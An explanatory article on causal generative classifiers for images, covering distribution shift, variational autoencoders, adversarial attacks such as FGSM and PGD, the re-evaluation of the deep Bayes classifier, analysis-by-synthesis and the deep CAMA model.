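# Causal generative classifiers: separating labels from nuisance factors to withstand distribution shift and adversarial attack

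## Why a classifier might need a model of causes

A classifier is a program that assigns an input, such as a photograph or a row of medical measurements, to one of a fixed set of classes. A causal generative classifier uses a model of how the label and other causes (position, lighting, background, an attacker's changes) together produce the input, then works backwards from the input to the most probable label. The approach combines two older bodies of work, the statistics of generative models and the theory of causal graphs. It aims to keep predictions accurate when the data change in ways unrelated to the label.

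### Two routes from input to label

Write x for the input and y for the label. Most neural-network classifiers are discriminative, which means that they map x directly to label probabilities, p(y|x). A generative classifier contains a model of how inputs arise from labels, p(x|y), and reaches its prediction through Bayes' rule:

p(y|x) = p(x|y) p(y) / p(x)

Here p(y) is how common each label is, and p(x) is the same for every label, so the classifier only has to compare p(x|y) p(y) across labels. For example, a generative digit classifier computes how probable an image would be if the writer had meant a 1, then a 2, and so on. It multiplies each probability by how common that digit is and picks the digit with the largest product.

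A model of p(x|y) has far more to describe than a model of p(y|x), because an image has thousands of pixels and a label is one of perhaps ten values. The statistician Vladimir Vapnik advised against solving a more general problem on the way to a specific one, and by 2001 most researchers agreed. That year Ng and Jordan, in *On Discriminative vs. Generative Classifiers*, tested this view on a matched pair of simple methods: logistic regression, which is discriminative, and naive Bayes, which is generative and treats the input's features as independent once the label is fixed. With unlimited data, logistic regression does at least as well. But it needs a number of training examples roughly proportional to the number of features, whereas naive Bayes can get close to its own final error, which is higher, with a number that grows only as the logarithm of the number of features. So the generative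 method can be more accurate when data are scarce. Their comparison assumed, as nearly all of statistical learning then did, that the test data come from the same distribution as the training data.

### When correlations break

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model is trained on and the data it is used on. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) gives an often-repeated thought experiment in which most training photographs of cows show green pasture and most of camels show desert. A network can reach a low training error by labelling green landscapes "cow" and beige ones "camel", but it then fails on a cow on a beach. The background is a nuisance factor, a cause of the input that should not affect the label. Its association with the label is a spurious correlation, which can change in new data.

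In *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025) explain why discriminative training can produce a classifier that relies on the landscape even when the animal is also in the picture. Once a spurious cue lets the network fit most examples confidently, the loss on those examples flattens out, leaving little gradient to push the network towards the features that define the class. The network then memorises the few examples where the cue fails. A generative classifier has to account for the whole input, so it cannot rely on the background alone. Li and colleagues apply this idea using large generative models without a causal graph.

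They also distinguish two kinds of shift. In subpopulation shift, the nuisance factor defines groups, some of which are rare in the training data, such as blond men in a set of celebrity photos. In domain shift, the data come from a new source, such as a hospital that stains its tissue slides differently.

The problem has persisted through several generations of models. Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos (2026), in *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias*, tested 194 public models that match images with text. In one test, the models had to identify the type of a car when both the background and a nearby object might suggest the wrong answer, and each model was scored on its worst combination of car type, background and object. Model size correlated well with accuracy on ordinary image recognition (0.68) and hardly at all with this worst-group accuracy (0.05). Where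 only the size of the image network varied, scaling up lowered worst-group accuracy by 4.2 points on average. Training data mattered much more: models trained on one curated collection averaged 78.7%, against 54.1% for an unfiltered collection of similar size. Anyone who argues for causal models has to address better data as an alternative that is easier to apply.

Robots show the same fault. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations in Vision-Language-Action Models via Predicting Domain-Invariant Latent Lookahead* (2026) reports simulated tests of a robot policy trained on several groups of tasks, each seen from a different camera view. When the experimenters swapped the views, the policy completed none of the commanded tasks and frequently carried out the task it had seen from that view in training instead.

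### Causal graphs and prediction against the arrows

The causal approach starts from an assumption about which parts of a system stay the same. A causal graph is a diagram whose arrows run from causes to effects. *Towards Causal Representation Learning* (Schölkopf, Locatello and colleagues, 2021) sets out the standard reading, in which each variable is a function of its direct causes and its own random noise. The joint distribution of the variables then splits into one factor per variable, conditional on that variable's direct causes, and each factor describes a mechanism.

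An intervention, written do(m), sets the variable m to a value from outside and cuts the arrows into it. Observing a value can lead to different conclusions than setting it. Open umbrellas are good evidence of rain, but closing them does not stop the rain. Similarly, the number of storks predicts the birth rate fairly well across Europe, but importing storks would not lead to more births. Both may have a common cause, perhaps economic development. A common cause that makes two variables correlate is called a confounder.

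Weather stations illustrate why we might expect causal mechanisms to be stable. Altitude affects temperature. Stations in Austria and Switzerland sit at different altitudes, so the joint distribution of altitude and temperature differs between the countries, but the distribution of temperature at a given altitude is nearly the same because the physics is the same. The distribution of altitude at a given temperature is not stable in this way. Schölkopf and his co-authors generalise this into a principle of independent mechanisms, which holds that changing one mechanism leaves the others unchanged. They also hypothesise that small distribution shifts usually come from changes in only a few mechanisms. A relation that stays the same across such shifts is called an invariant mechanism, and whether a given dataset has one is an empirical question.

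*On Causal and Anticausal Learning* (Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues, 2012) uses handwriting to illustrate anticausal prediction, which means predicting a cause from its effect. A person intends to write a 7, and that intention moves the hand that produces the image. The label causes the image, so a classifier that infers the label from the image is making an anticausal prediction. A later retrospective, *Causality for Machine Learning* (2019), describes the earlier observation that many machine-learning classifiers seemed to predict in this direction.

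The causal direction matters because p(x|y), the mechanism in the handwriting case, need not change when some digits become more common, whereas p(y|x), which a discriminative classifier learns, does. For example, if a scrawl is twice as probable under "7" as under "1", the probability that it is a 7 is two thirds when the two digits are equally common, but one third when 1s are four times as common. The 2012 paper therefore recommends modelling p(x|y) first and inverting it with Bayes' rule, so that a user can insert the new label frequencies without changing the model of p(x|y).

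That argument concerns a system of two variables with no unobserved confounder. Add a nuisance factor m, such as the background, and a confounder that influences both m and the label, such as the places where photographers happened to go. Now

p(x|y) = Σ p(x|y, m) p(m|y), summing over the values of m.

The first factor, p(x|y, m), describes how an object and a background produce an image. The second, p(m|y), describes how often each background accompanies each label, and it introduces the spurious correlation. A generative classifier's p(x|y) therefore combines a stable mechanism with frequencies that may change. A causal generative classifier tries to keep p(x|y, m) and replace p(m|y) with a distribution that does not depend on the label, as if someone had set the background by intervention.

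In *Invariant and Transportable Representations for Anti-Causal Domain Shifts* (2022), Jiang and Veitch formally defined shifts of this kind as those in which the causal graph is the same in every domain and only the distribution of the confounder varies. They also noted that the popular method of predicting the label from its direct causes alone does not work here, because if the label causes everything in the input, it has no causes there to predict from. No method can guard against every shift, since for any fixed predictor one can construct a domain in which it does badly, so a claim of robustness must specify what may change.

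### Shape and background: a worked example

Suppose two classes, A and B, are equally common and each image has two cues to its label, shape and background. Shape matches the label in 80% of images, whatever their source. Background matches it in 95% of the training images. Given the label, errors in the two cues are independent.

Take an image in which shape points to A and background to B. Bayes' rule gives the odds of A against B:

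(0.80/0.20) × (0.05/0.95) = 4 × 0.05/0.95 = 0.21

The probability of A is about 17%, so a well-trained classifier predicts B. When the cues agree, the odds are 4 × 19, or 76 to 1, for the class they both indicate. The prediction always follows the background, and shape changes only the classifier's confidence. Its accuracy is therefore the rate at which background and label agree.

| Background in the new data | Classifier trained on both cues | Shape alone | Best possible after retraining |
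|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees with the label 95% of the time, as in training | 95% | 80% | 95% |
| Random | 50% | 80% | 80% |
| Agrees 5% of the time (correlation reversed) | 5% | 80% | 95% |

The classifier's confidence does not show when it is likely to be wrong. With the correlation reversed, the two cues still agree in 23% of images. On those images, the classifier assigns its prediction a probability of nearly 99% but is right about 17% of the time.

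Arjovsky and colleagues ran a similar experiment, Colored MNIST, on standard handwritten digits. The label was "low digit" or "high digit", and some labels were flipped at random so that the digit's shape agreed with the label 75% of the time. The colour of the ink agreed with it 80% of the time in one training set, 90% in another and 10% in the test set. Ordinary training reached 87.4% accuracy on the training data and 17.1% on the test data. A network given grey images scored 73.5% and 73.0%, close to the 75% that an ideal colour-blind classifier would get on both. Their own method, which is designed to learn a representation on which the same final classifier is optimal in every training set, scored 70.8% and 66.9%. The method does not always generalise better, however. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) reduces the problem to two binary cues, as in the example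 above, and constructs a simple setting in which the method selects a predictor that generalises worse.

Separating the factors costs the shape-only classifier 15 points of accuracy when nothing shifts, and it does better only if the agreement between background and label falls below 80%. Jiang and Veitch argue more generally that an invariant predictor is unlikely to be the best one in any particular domain, because it discards information that may be highly predictive there. They therefore pair it with a correction that a user can fit from a few labelled examples in the new domain. Even when the link between background and label is reversed, the background helps predict the label once the reversal is known. The last column of the table shows the most such a correction could achieve.

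Generative training alone does not help. With unlimited data, a generative classifier learns that shape matches the label 80% of the time and background 95% of the time, combines these figures using Bayes' rule and gets the same odds of 0.21. Its accuracy therefore falls to 5%, as the discriminative classifier's does. Because both kinds of training give the same p(y|x) in this ideal limit, any advantage that Li and colleagues find for generative training must come from how models learn from limited data. To get the shape-only answer, the modeller has to split p(x|y) into shape and background factors and neutralise the background factor, which raises the odds from 0.21 to 4 when shape and background conflict.

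A classifier cannot learn that it should neutralise the background from a single training set in which the background is the better cue. That information must come from elsewhere, such as a causal graph that the modeller supplies or several training sets in which the correlation between background and label varies.

### Latent variables and the evidence lower bound

The example provides shape and background as separate cues, but a photograph provides only pixels, so a model must infer both cues before it can treat them differently. They are latent variables, quantities that the model assumes but never observes.

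Kingma and Welling (2013), in *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes*, introduced a tool that many causal generative classifiers rely on, the variational autoencoder. It assumes that nature first draws a latent variable z from a simple distribution p(z) and then produces the input from it. One neural network, the decoder, models the second step, p(x|z). To find how probable an input is, one would have to add up the contributions of every possible z, and with a neural network in the formula that sum is out of reach. So a second network, the encoder, proposes the values of z that could plausibly have produced the input. Its output is a distribution, q(z|x), and it gives a bound that a computer can estimate:

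log p(x) ≥ E[log p(x|z)] − KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z)), with the average E taken over z drawn from q(z|x).

The right-hand side is the evidence lower bound, or ELBO. Its first term is high when the decoder can rebuild the input from values of z sampled from the encoder. The second term penalises the encoder when its distribution over z is far from p(z), as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Training adjusts both networks to raise the bound. *An Introduction to Variational Autoencoders* (2019) explains that the gap between the two sides measures the encoder's error and is zero when the encoder's distribution over z equals the true posterior.

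To turn this model into a classifier, we let the decoder depend on the label as well, compute the bound once for each candidate label, and use the results in place of log p(x|y). The label with the highest bound may not have the highest likelihood, because the gap between the bound and the log-likelihood may be wider for one label than for another. The ELBO also doesn't require shape and background to be encoded in separate latent variables, so a model can reconstruct its inputs very well with the two thoroughly mixed.

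### Perturbations that someone chooses

Shifts like the cow on a beach are unintentional. An adversarial perturbation is a small change that an attacker makes to an input to cause a misclassification. "Small" usually means that no pixel's value changes by more than a limit ε.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, showed how cheaply an attacker can find one. The gradient of the classifier's loss with respect to the input gives, for every pixel, the direction that makes the error worse. Their fast gradient sign method (FGSM) moves every pixel by the full ε in that direction:

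x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ loss)

Each pixel changes only slightly, but all the changes push the network's output in the same direction, so their effects add up over many pixels. With ε at a quarter of the full brightness range, one network misclassified 89.4% of the altered handwritten digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

Projected gradient descent (PGD), the stronger version, takes many small steps of this kind and pulls the image back within the limit ε after each one. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) made PGD the core of a defence called adversarial training. Each training step uses the attack to look for the permitted perturbation that raises the loss most, then adjusts the network's weights to lower the loss on that input. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes, the network's clean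 accuracy, meaning accuracy on unaltered inputs, was 87.3%, compared with 95.2% after ordinary training. Its robust accuracy, meaning accuracy on attacked inputs, was 56.1% under FGSM and 45.8% under twenty steps of PGD, with ε at 8 on the 255-step brightness scale. The gap between the two robust accuracies is a reason to distrust any defence tested only against the one-step attack, FGSM.

Adversarial training has improved considerably since then, but it still lowers clean accuracy. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 adversarially trained models with ordinary ones. The most robust CIFAR-10 model among them has 75.28% robust accuracy at the same ε and 93.6% clean accuracy, 5.9 points below the best ordinary model. Compared with ordinary models of the same or a closely related architecture, adversarially trained models had average clean accuracy 3.5 to 17.5 points lower, depending on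 the dataset and the type of perturbation.

The method also protects only against the perturbations that its designer included in training, and Li and colleagues cite earlier findings that resistance to attack does not carry over to natural distribution shift. A causal model could treat both problems together. In such a model, the attacker's change is another cause of the input besides the label, and the classifier should discount it as it discounts lighting or position. Deep CAMA, a causal generative classifier for images, explicitly models attacks this way. But an attack, unlike lighting, can depend on the classifier's weights. An attacker with access to the model can follow the gradient through the encoder, the decoder and the bound to search for inputs on which the model of causes is wrong.

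## The deep Bayes classifier and the attack that defeated it

The deep Bayes classifier, a variational autoencoder that includes the label, is the direct forerunner of deep CAMA. *Are Generative Classifiers More Robust to Adversarial Attacks?* (Li, Bradshaw and Sharma, 2019; first circulated in 2018) introduced it. The model has one latent variable, z, and no separate variable for nuisance factors. It did well against the standard attacks of the time, but in a 2020 re-evaluation its accuracy under attack fell below 5%. Later causal models reuse many of its parts, so the reasons for its failure are relevant to them too.

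### Why an attacked image should look improbable

Most possible arrays of pixels look like noise. The images of any one class occupy a thin region among them, called the data manifold. According to the off-manifold conjecture, an adversarial perturbation works by pushing an image out of this region, where the network had no training data and its output is more or less arbitrary. A discriminative classifier must still divide its probability among the labels there, and it often assigns a high probability to one of them.

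A generative classifier also computes log p(x, y), the log-probability of the image together with each label. If an attacker pushes a picture of a cat off the data manifold, its likelihood should fall under both "cat" and "dog". To get the label "dog", the attacker has to make the picture more probable as a dog than as a cat. With a perfect model, the resulting picture would either be so ambiguous that a person would hesitate too, or have such a low likelihood that the system could reject it.

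Earlier defences had used a generative model to clean up images before an ordinary network classified them. Li, Bradshaw and Sharma objected that the two models may rely on different features, so the generative model can miss inputs that fool the classifier. Deep Bayes uses a single model for both tasks. Li and colleagues acknowledged that other researchers had already used a synthetic task with spheres to challenge the conjecture.

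### Seven ways to connect label, image and latent variable

The joint distribution p(x, z, y) can split into factors in several ways, each with its own graph. The paper compared seven.

| Model | Factorisation | Type |
|---|---|---|
| GFZ | p(z) p(y\|z) p(x\|z, y) | generative |
| GFY | p(y) p(z\|y) p(x\|z, y) | generative |
| GBZ | p(z) p(y\|z) p(x\|z) | generative |
| GBY | p(y) p(z\|y) p(x\|z) | generative |
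| DFX | p(x) p(z\|x) p(y\|z, x) | discriminative |
| DFZ | p(z) p(x\|z) p(y\|z, x) | mostly discriminative |
| DBX | p(x) p(z\|x) p(y\|z) | discriminative |

The middle letter shows whether the graph is fully connected (F) or a bottleneck (B), in which label and image are linked only through z. The last letter names the variable that comes first. GFZ and GBZ treat z as a confounder of label and image, while GFY and GBY start from the label, as in the handwriting example. GBZ, which was the most robust, has no arrow between label and image. Read as a causal graph, it implies that intervening on the label would leave the image unchanged, which is implausible for handwritten digits. The comparison selected graphs for their resistance to attack, and a graph can resist attack without describing how images arise.

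To score a candidate label c, the encoder takes the image and c and proposes K values of z (ten in the experiments). The score is

score(c) = log [ (1/K) Σₖ p(x, zₖ, c) / q(zₖ|x, c) ]

Dividing by q corrects for the encoder's proposing some values of z more often than others. The result estimates log p(x, c), usually more tightly than the ELBO does, and a softmax turns the scores into label probabilities. In GBZ, the logarithm of each ratio is a sum of four terms:

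log p(x|z) + log p(c|z) + log p(z) − log q(z|x, c)

The first of the four terms measures how well the decoder rebuilds the image. The second comes from a separate network that predicts the label from z. The other two compare z with the prior and with the encoder's proposal distribution. In DFX and DBX, p(x) is the same for every label and cancels, so how improbable an image is does not affect the prediction.

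Three rules then decide whether to reject an input:

- Marginal detection rejects an image when log p(x) is unusually low.
- Logit detection rejects it when log p(x, y) is unusually low for the label that the classifier has just predicted.
- KL detection compares the vector of label probabilities with the average vector for training images of the predicted class, and rejects the image when the Kullback–Leibler divergence between them is too large. It works with discriminative classifiers as well.

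The experimenters set each threshold so that the rule rejected 5% of clean training images.

### Results against standard attacks

The main tests used MNIST, the standard set of handwritten digits, and a two-class task of telling aeroplanes from frogs in CIFAR-10. The attacker could use the classifier's gradients but did not know about the detector. The table gives accuracy under PGD and under the momentum iterative method (MIM), a similar attack that carries some of each step's direction into the next. Pixel values run from 0 to 1. The last row gives results for a discriminative network that randomly switches off some of its units.

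| Classifier | MNIST, PGD, ε = 0.3 | MNIST, MIM, ε = 0.3 | Planes/frogs, PGD, ε = 0.1 | Planes/frogs, MIM, ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GBZ | 32.5% | 5.6% | 67.4% | 40.4% |
| GFZ | 7.7% | 9.0% | 21.7% | 15.2% |
| GFY | 5.6% | 6.8% | 25.8% | 16.5% |
| GBY | 9.0% | 1.5% | 25.7% | 14.6% |
| DBX | 6.0% | 19.7% | 0.7% | 1.2% |
| DFX, DFZ | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Bayesian neural network | 0.5% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 0.9% |

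On images of planes and frogs, every generative model did much better under attack than every discriminative one. However, the generative models were less accurate on clean images, at 89% to 92% against 95% to 97% for the others. The attack figures don't reflect this difference, because they cover only the 1,577 test images that all the models had classified correctly.

Adding momentum to the attack cut GBZ's accuracy on MNIST from 32.5% to 5.6%, well below the 19.7% of the discriminative DBX. At this attack strength, the case for GBZ rested on detection, because the logit rule caught 99.9% of the successful momentum attacks on MNIST, though only 25% of those on planes and frogs.

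On the complete CIFAR-10 task, the fully generative models GFZ and GFY classified fewer than half of the clean images correctly. Training the generative classifiers on features from a middle layer of VGG16, a discriminative image network with 93.6% clean accuracy, instead of on pixels raised their clean accuracy to about 90%. Under PGD with ε = 0.02, GBZ kept 38.3% accuracy while VGG16 alone fell to 0.6%, and KL detection caught 93% of the successful attacks.

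Li, Bradshaw and Sharma also designed an adaptive attack that accounted for the random draws of z and for the detector. On MNIST with ε = 0.2, accounting for the random draws cut GBZ's accuracy from 57.4% to 35.5%, but the logit rule detected 90.7% of the successful attacks. When they weighted the attack heavily towards evading that rule, detection fell to 11.5%, but GBZ's accuracy rose to 90.5%. They concluded that an attacker could not defeat the classifier and the detector together.

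Their figures for planes and frogs cast doubt on that conclusion. When the attack on GBY also targeted the logit rule, GBY's accuracy was 29.2%, and the rule caught only 1.8% of the successful attacks. About 70% of the attacked images therefore fooled the classifier and escaped detection. The researchers suggested that the attack had found a hole in the model's density near the manifold, and attributed this to comparing images pixel by pixel.

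### The 2020 re-evaluation

Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) re-examined thirteen published defences in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*. They substantially reduced the accuracy of all thirteen, although nearly all had already undergone some adaptive evaluation. For deep Bayes, they tested GBZ using the original code and trained models.

Accuracy fell below 5% on MNIST at ε = 0.3 and on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255 (about 0.03). The MNIST result is barely lower than the 5.6% that the momentum attack had already reached. Detection rates changed more. The new attacks weren't designed to evade the KL detector, yet they triggered it only 20% of the time on MNIST and 10% on CIFAR-10, where the original tests had reported rates above 90%. When Tramèr and colleagues also targeted the detector, they fooled it and the CIFAR-10 classifier at the same time in every case.

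They also found that only one of the four terms in the score, the label prediction from z, varied much from one candidate label to the next. So although GBZ contained a full model of the image, it chose the label mainly through a network that mapped z to a label. This weakens the off-manifold argument, which requires the image's likelihood to differ sharply between the right label and the wrong ones.

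When the MNIST model classified the same clean test image repeatedly, it gave the wrong label 5% to 10% of the time. Its scores are noisy because they depend on ten random values of z, and this noise sometimes gives the wrong label the highest score. Each adversarial image against the MNIST classifier and detector succeeded about 90% of the time. When the evaluators fixed the random draws, which did not change the model's accuracy, the success rate reached 100%.

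### How noise and complexity pass for robustness

A robustness test measures accuracy only under the attacks the testers tried. An attack can fail because no harmful perturbation exists within the limit or because the search missed one, and the measured accuracy is the same in both cases. Measured accuracy is therefore only an upper bound on accuracy against the best attack.

Complexity makes adversarial perturbations harder to find. GBZ combines three networks and four score terms through logarithms and exponentials, and an attack that treats them all alike can progress slowly even when one term decides the label. The original results suggest that this happened. With ε = 0.5, an attacker can turn any MNIST image uniformly grey, leaving nothing to recognise. A classifier that gives all grey images the same label would then be right about 10% of the time. GBZ's accuracy at ε = 0.5 was 27.2%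 under FGSM and 11.6% under PGD, so both attacks missed perturbations that certainly existed.

The gradient is noisy because each evaluation uses different random draws of z. Li, Bradshaw and Sharma had checked for misleading gradients by running attacks that did not use the model's exact gradient. These attacks did worse than PGD, which the researchers took as evidence that the gradients were sound. But noise in the scores also disturbs a gradient estimated from them, so one of these attacks could fail for the same reason as PGD. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) recommends a more direct check: fixing the randomness and attacking again. If the attack still fails, it is probably faulty.

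Sampling noise can also make a deployed system easier to fool. Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, point out that a classifier that is right with probability p on each try will be right N times in a row with probability pᴺ. At GBZ's error rates of 5% to 10%, someone who submitted the same clean digit ten times would have a 40% to 65% chance of seeing at least one mistake. Lucas and colleagues also fixed the random seed in three randomised defences. Two were about as robust as before. The third, a diffusion-based defence, fell from 88% to 67% with a single noise pattern but recovered fully when it alternated among three patterns. Most of the protection had come from averaging or denoising, which do not need fresh randomness.

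### Analysis by synthesis

Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018) developed a similar classifier in parallel in *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST*. Their analysis-by-synthesis model (ABS) trains a separate variational autoencoder for each digit and, in effect, measures how well each one can redraw the image. It corresponds to GFY in the table of factorisations. An encoder is a neural network that an attacker can fool, so ABS uses its encoders only in training. At test time, it tries 8,000 random values of z for each class and improves the best one with 50 steps of gradient descent.

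The evaluation measured perturbations in three ways: by the largest change to any pixel (L∞), the overall length of the change (L2) and the number of altered pixels (L0). The table gives accuracy under the strongest attack found for each image. The binary versions first round every pixel to black or white.

| Model | Clean | L2 ≤ 1.5 | L∞ ≤ 0.3 | L0 ≤ 12 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 99.1% | 8% | 0% | 19% |
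| Binary ordinary network | 98.5% | 3% | 64% | 38% |
| Adversarially trained (Mądry and colleagues) | 98.8% | 35% | 88% | 0% |
| ABS | 99.0% | 80% | 8% | 78% |
| Binary ABS | 99.0% | 39% | 77% | 82% |

Adversarial training with L∞ perturbations gave little protection against L2 and L0 perturbations. ABS did far better on both, and many of the images that fooled it looked to people like something between two digits. But its success on L∞ came mostly from rounding the pixels, which also raised an ordinary network's accuracy under L∞ attack from 0% to 64%.

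Schott and colleagues also derived a minimum L2 perturbation, on average 0.69, below which no attack can succeed. This minimum exists because the decoder's output is Gaussian, so an image's likelihood under each class can change only gradually as the image changes. The guarantee assumes that the search over z finds the best value. The best attacks needed a median perturbation of 2.3, and the smallest perturbation that would succeed may lie anywhere between the two figures. The researchers conceded that gradients are hard to compute through their search, which might have given ABS an unfair advantage, and they built an attack specifically for it. Tramèr and colleagues left open whether their own methods would work on ABS.

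The approach did not extend to photographs; a preliminary version reached only 54% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10. Even so, *Your VAR Model is Secretly an Efficient and Explainable Generative Classifier* (2025) cites both ABS and deep Bayes as evidence that generative classifiers are more robust.

### A nearly perfect model that an attacker can fool

Fetaya, Jacobsen and colleagues (2019) proved in *Understanding the Limitations of Conditional Generative Models* that even a generative model close to the true distribution is not guaranteed to detect attacks.

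The counterexample has two equally common classes in a high-dimensional space. Nearly all points of class 0 lie in a thin shell around a ball of radius 1, and a small fraction λ₁ lie inside the ball. Nearly all points of class 1 lie much further out, and a far smaller fraction λ₂ lie inside the ball. A point inside the ball should therefore be classified as class 0.

The model is exact for class 1. For class 0, its only error is spreading the probability evenly over the ball and shell together. In many dimensions, almost all of that volume is in the shell, so the model gives the inside of the ball almost no probability under class 0 and labels every point there class 1. An attacker can take a class 0 point from the shell and move it inwards by the shell's thickness, Δ. The point still belongs to class 0, but the model now labels it class 1. The model also gives the moved point a higher likelihood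 than the original, so no rule that rejects improbable inputs will catch the attack.

With 784 dimensions, one for each pixel in an MNIST digit, and Δ = 0.1, λ₁ = 1/1,000 and λ₂ = 1/1,000,000, the ball has less than one part in 10³² of the combined volume. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true distribution and the model is only about 0.03, yet nearly every class 0 point, and so almost half of all the data, is open to an undetectable attack. The proof rules out a general guarantee, but it does not show that every accurate model is vulnerable, because the result depends on the geometry of the data.

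Fetaya and colleagues then tested normalising flows, which compute the likelihood exactly and so need no ELBO or random draws of z. The best reached 99.3% clean accuracy on MNIST and 84.0% on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-10, a gradient-based attack aimed at both classifier and detector succeeded at most 6% of the time, but an attack that used only the model's decisions succeeded every time. The decision-only attack failed completely on MNIST, although a simpler version that ignored the detector got past the detector on 36% to 43% of the digits.

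To explain the difference, they blended pairs of real images from different classes. On MNIST, the likelihood dropped in the middle of the blend, and only 0.5% of pairs had a path along which every image passed the detector. On CIFAR-10, the blends were slightly more probable on average than the real photographs, and every blend of all 1,179 pairs passed. The detector was strict enough to reject about a fifth of the genuine test images.

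### Which failures other generative classifiers share

Whether the label-prediction term dominates depends on the factorisation. GBZ and GFZ contain p(y|z), a network that can determine the label almost alone, whereas GFY and GBY have no such term. Lacking it did not make them more robust in the original tests, where both had lower accuracy than GBZ under PGD, and Tramèr and colleagues did not examine them. Sampling noise does not depend on the graph, and drawing more samples of z reduces it but slows prediction. The CIFAR-10 result is also partly due to VGG16, because a generative classifier built on a discriminative network's features inherits that network's vulnerability.

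The label's weak influence on the likelihood is a much more general problem. A model is 99.999% sure of one label out of ten when the image is about a million times as probable under that label as under each of the others, a gap of roughly 6 in base-10 logarithms. The log-likelihood of a whole image runs into the thousands and varies by far more than 6 between ordinary images. An image paired with the wrong label therefore does not stand out as improbable, even when the classifier is confident and correct. Training has the same imbalance, since a model that ignores the label loses very little likelihood. Fetaya and colleagues' flow reached only 56.8% accuracy on CIFAR-10 until they gave classification extra weight. *Generative Models as a Robust Alternative for Image Classification*, a Berkeley thesis, describes a related difficulty on photographs. A powerful generator can reconstruct images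 unlike those it was trained on, so a good reconstruction is weak evidence for a class.

Fetaya and colleagues traced the problem to variation unrelated to the label. They replaced the black backgrounds of MNIST digits with greyscale CIFAR-10 photographs, which kept the digits as legible as before but made the images much harder to model. Clean accuracy stayed at 98%, but blends of two images now passed as real, as they had on CIFAR-10. In deep Bayes, the single variable z must represent the background and everything else that varies. Deep CAMA gives some nuisance factors their own variable, but it still scores labels with a likelihood over the whole image, so its attack results need the same scrutiny.

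## How deep CAMA separates the label from manipulations

*A Causal View on Robustness of Neural Networks* (Zhang, Zhang and Li, 2020) splits the latent variable of deep Bayes in two. In its deep causal manipulation augmented model, or deep CAMA, the variable m represents causes that can be manipulated, such as a digit's position in the frame, and z represents those that cannot, such as writing style. If the model can estimate m from an image, it can discount m when predicting the label.

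### What counts as a valid attack

In the causal graph, arrows run from y, z and m into the input x. Zhang and colleagues draw three versions of it. In the first, nothing else connects the three causes. In the second, the label y also causes m, and in the third, a confounder influences both y and m.

"A Causal View on Robustness of Neural Networks" defines a valid perturbation as an intervention on the manipulable causes m that produces a new input while keeping the original label y and the other causes z. Intervening on the label or its causes doesn't qualify, because it changes the right answer. Intervening on z is impossible by definition, because z contains only causes that nobody can set in the application at hand, such as genetic causes. Someone therefore has to decide which causes belong in m for each application. Lighting might belong there for a street camera but not for a scanner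 in a sealed box.

This differs from the usual definition of an attack, which limits how much each pixel's value may change. Shifting a digit by a third of the image's width turns many pixels from black to white or white to black, a change far larger than any normal ε allows, but it is a valid perturbation because the label and style stay the same.

Zhang and colleagues treat the mechanism by which y, z and m jointly produce x as invariant. A classifier that has learned this mechanism can infer what happened to m and account for it.

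### The decoder and the two encoders

Deep CAMA follows the first version of the graph:

p(x, y, z, m) = p(m) p(z) p(y) p(x|y, z, m)

The label may well influence m in the training data. Zhang and colleagues argue that they can ignore this influence because an intervention do(m) cuts the arrows into m, which reduces the second and third versions to the first for manipulated inputs.

In the decoder, three separate networks turn y, z and m into lists of features, and a fourth network merges the features into an image. In the version for handwritten digits, z has 64 dimensions and m has 32. The encoder has two parts:

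q(z, m|x, y) = q(m|x) q(z|x, y, m)

The first part, q(m|x), estimates the manipulation from the image alone. The second estimates the style from the image, a candidate label and the estimated manipulation.

The graph does not justify leaving y out of q(m|x). Two independent causes of an effect become dependent once the effect is known. If the lawn is wet and the sprinkler was off, it probably rained. Similarly, once the image is known, the label carries information about m. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the omission is an assumption about the encoder, which they make so that the network learns to infer m from the image alone. They credit this for the model's ability to learn new manipulations. It also means that every candidate label is evaluated with the same estimate of m. An encoder that took the label as input could infer a different manipulation for each one, including whichever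 would make a wrong label fit.

### Training on clean and manipulated data

For clean training images, Zhang and colleagues set m to a null value, 0, and maximise a lower bound on log p(x, y|do(m=0)):

ELBO(x, y, do(m=0)) = E[log p(x|y, z, m=0) + log p(y) + log p(z) − log q(z|x, y, m=0)]

The average is over values of z drawn from q(z|x, y, m=0). Neither p(m) nor q(m|x) appears in this bound, so clean images do not train the encoder for m. With these images, the decoder receives only m=0, so the model learns how label and style produce an image, but not what a manipulation does.

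If manipulated images are available as well, the model has to know only that they are manipulated. It does not need a description of the manipulation or a clean copy of the same image. Someone who does know the manipulation's value, m₀, can train with do(m=m₀). In their own experiments, Zhang and colleagues had the model infer m, using the ordinary bound:

ELBO(x, y) = E[log p(x, y, z, m) − log q(z, m|x, y)]

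The full objective is a weighted sum of the two averages:

λ · (average of ELBO(x, y, do(m=0)) over clean data) + (1 − λ) · (average of ELBO(x, y) over manipulated data)

This objective encourages z and m to encode different things. Because m is 0 for clean images, z must encode every difference between two clean images with the same label. In manipulated images, m can encode whatever the decoder cannot already draw from label and style. But nothing prevents z from encoding the manipulation too. A reviewer warned in the NeurIPS reviews of *A Causal View on Robustness of Neural Networks* (2020) that z might still encode some nuisance information, and suggested an explicit term to make z and m independent.

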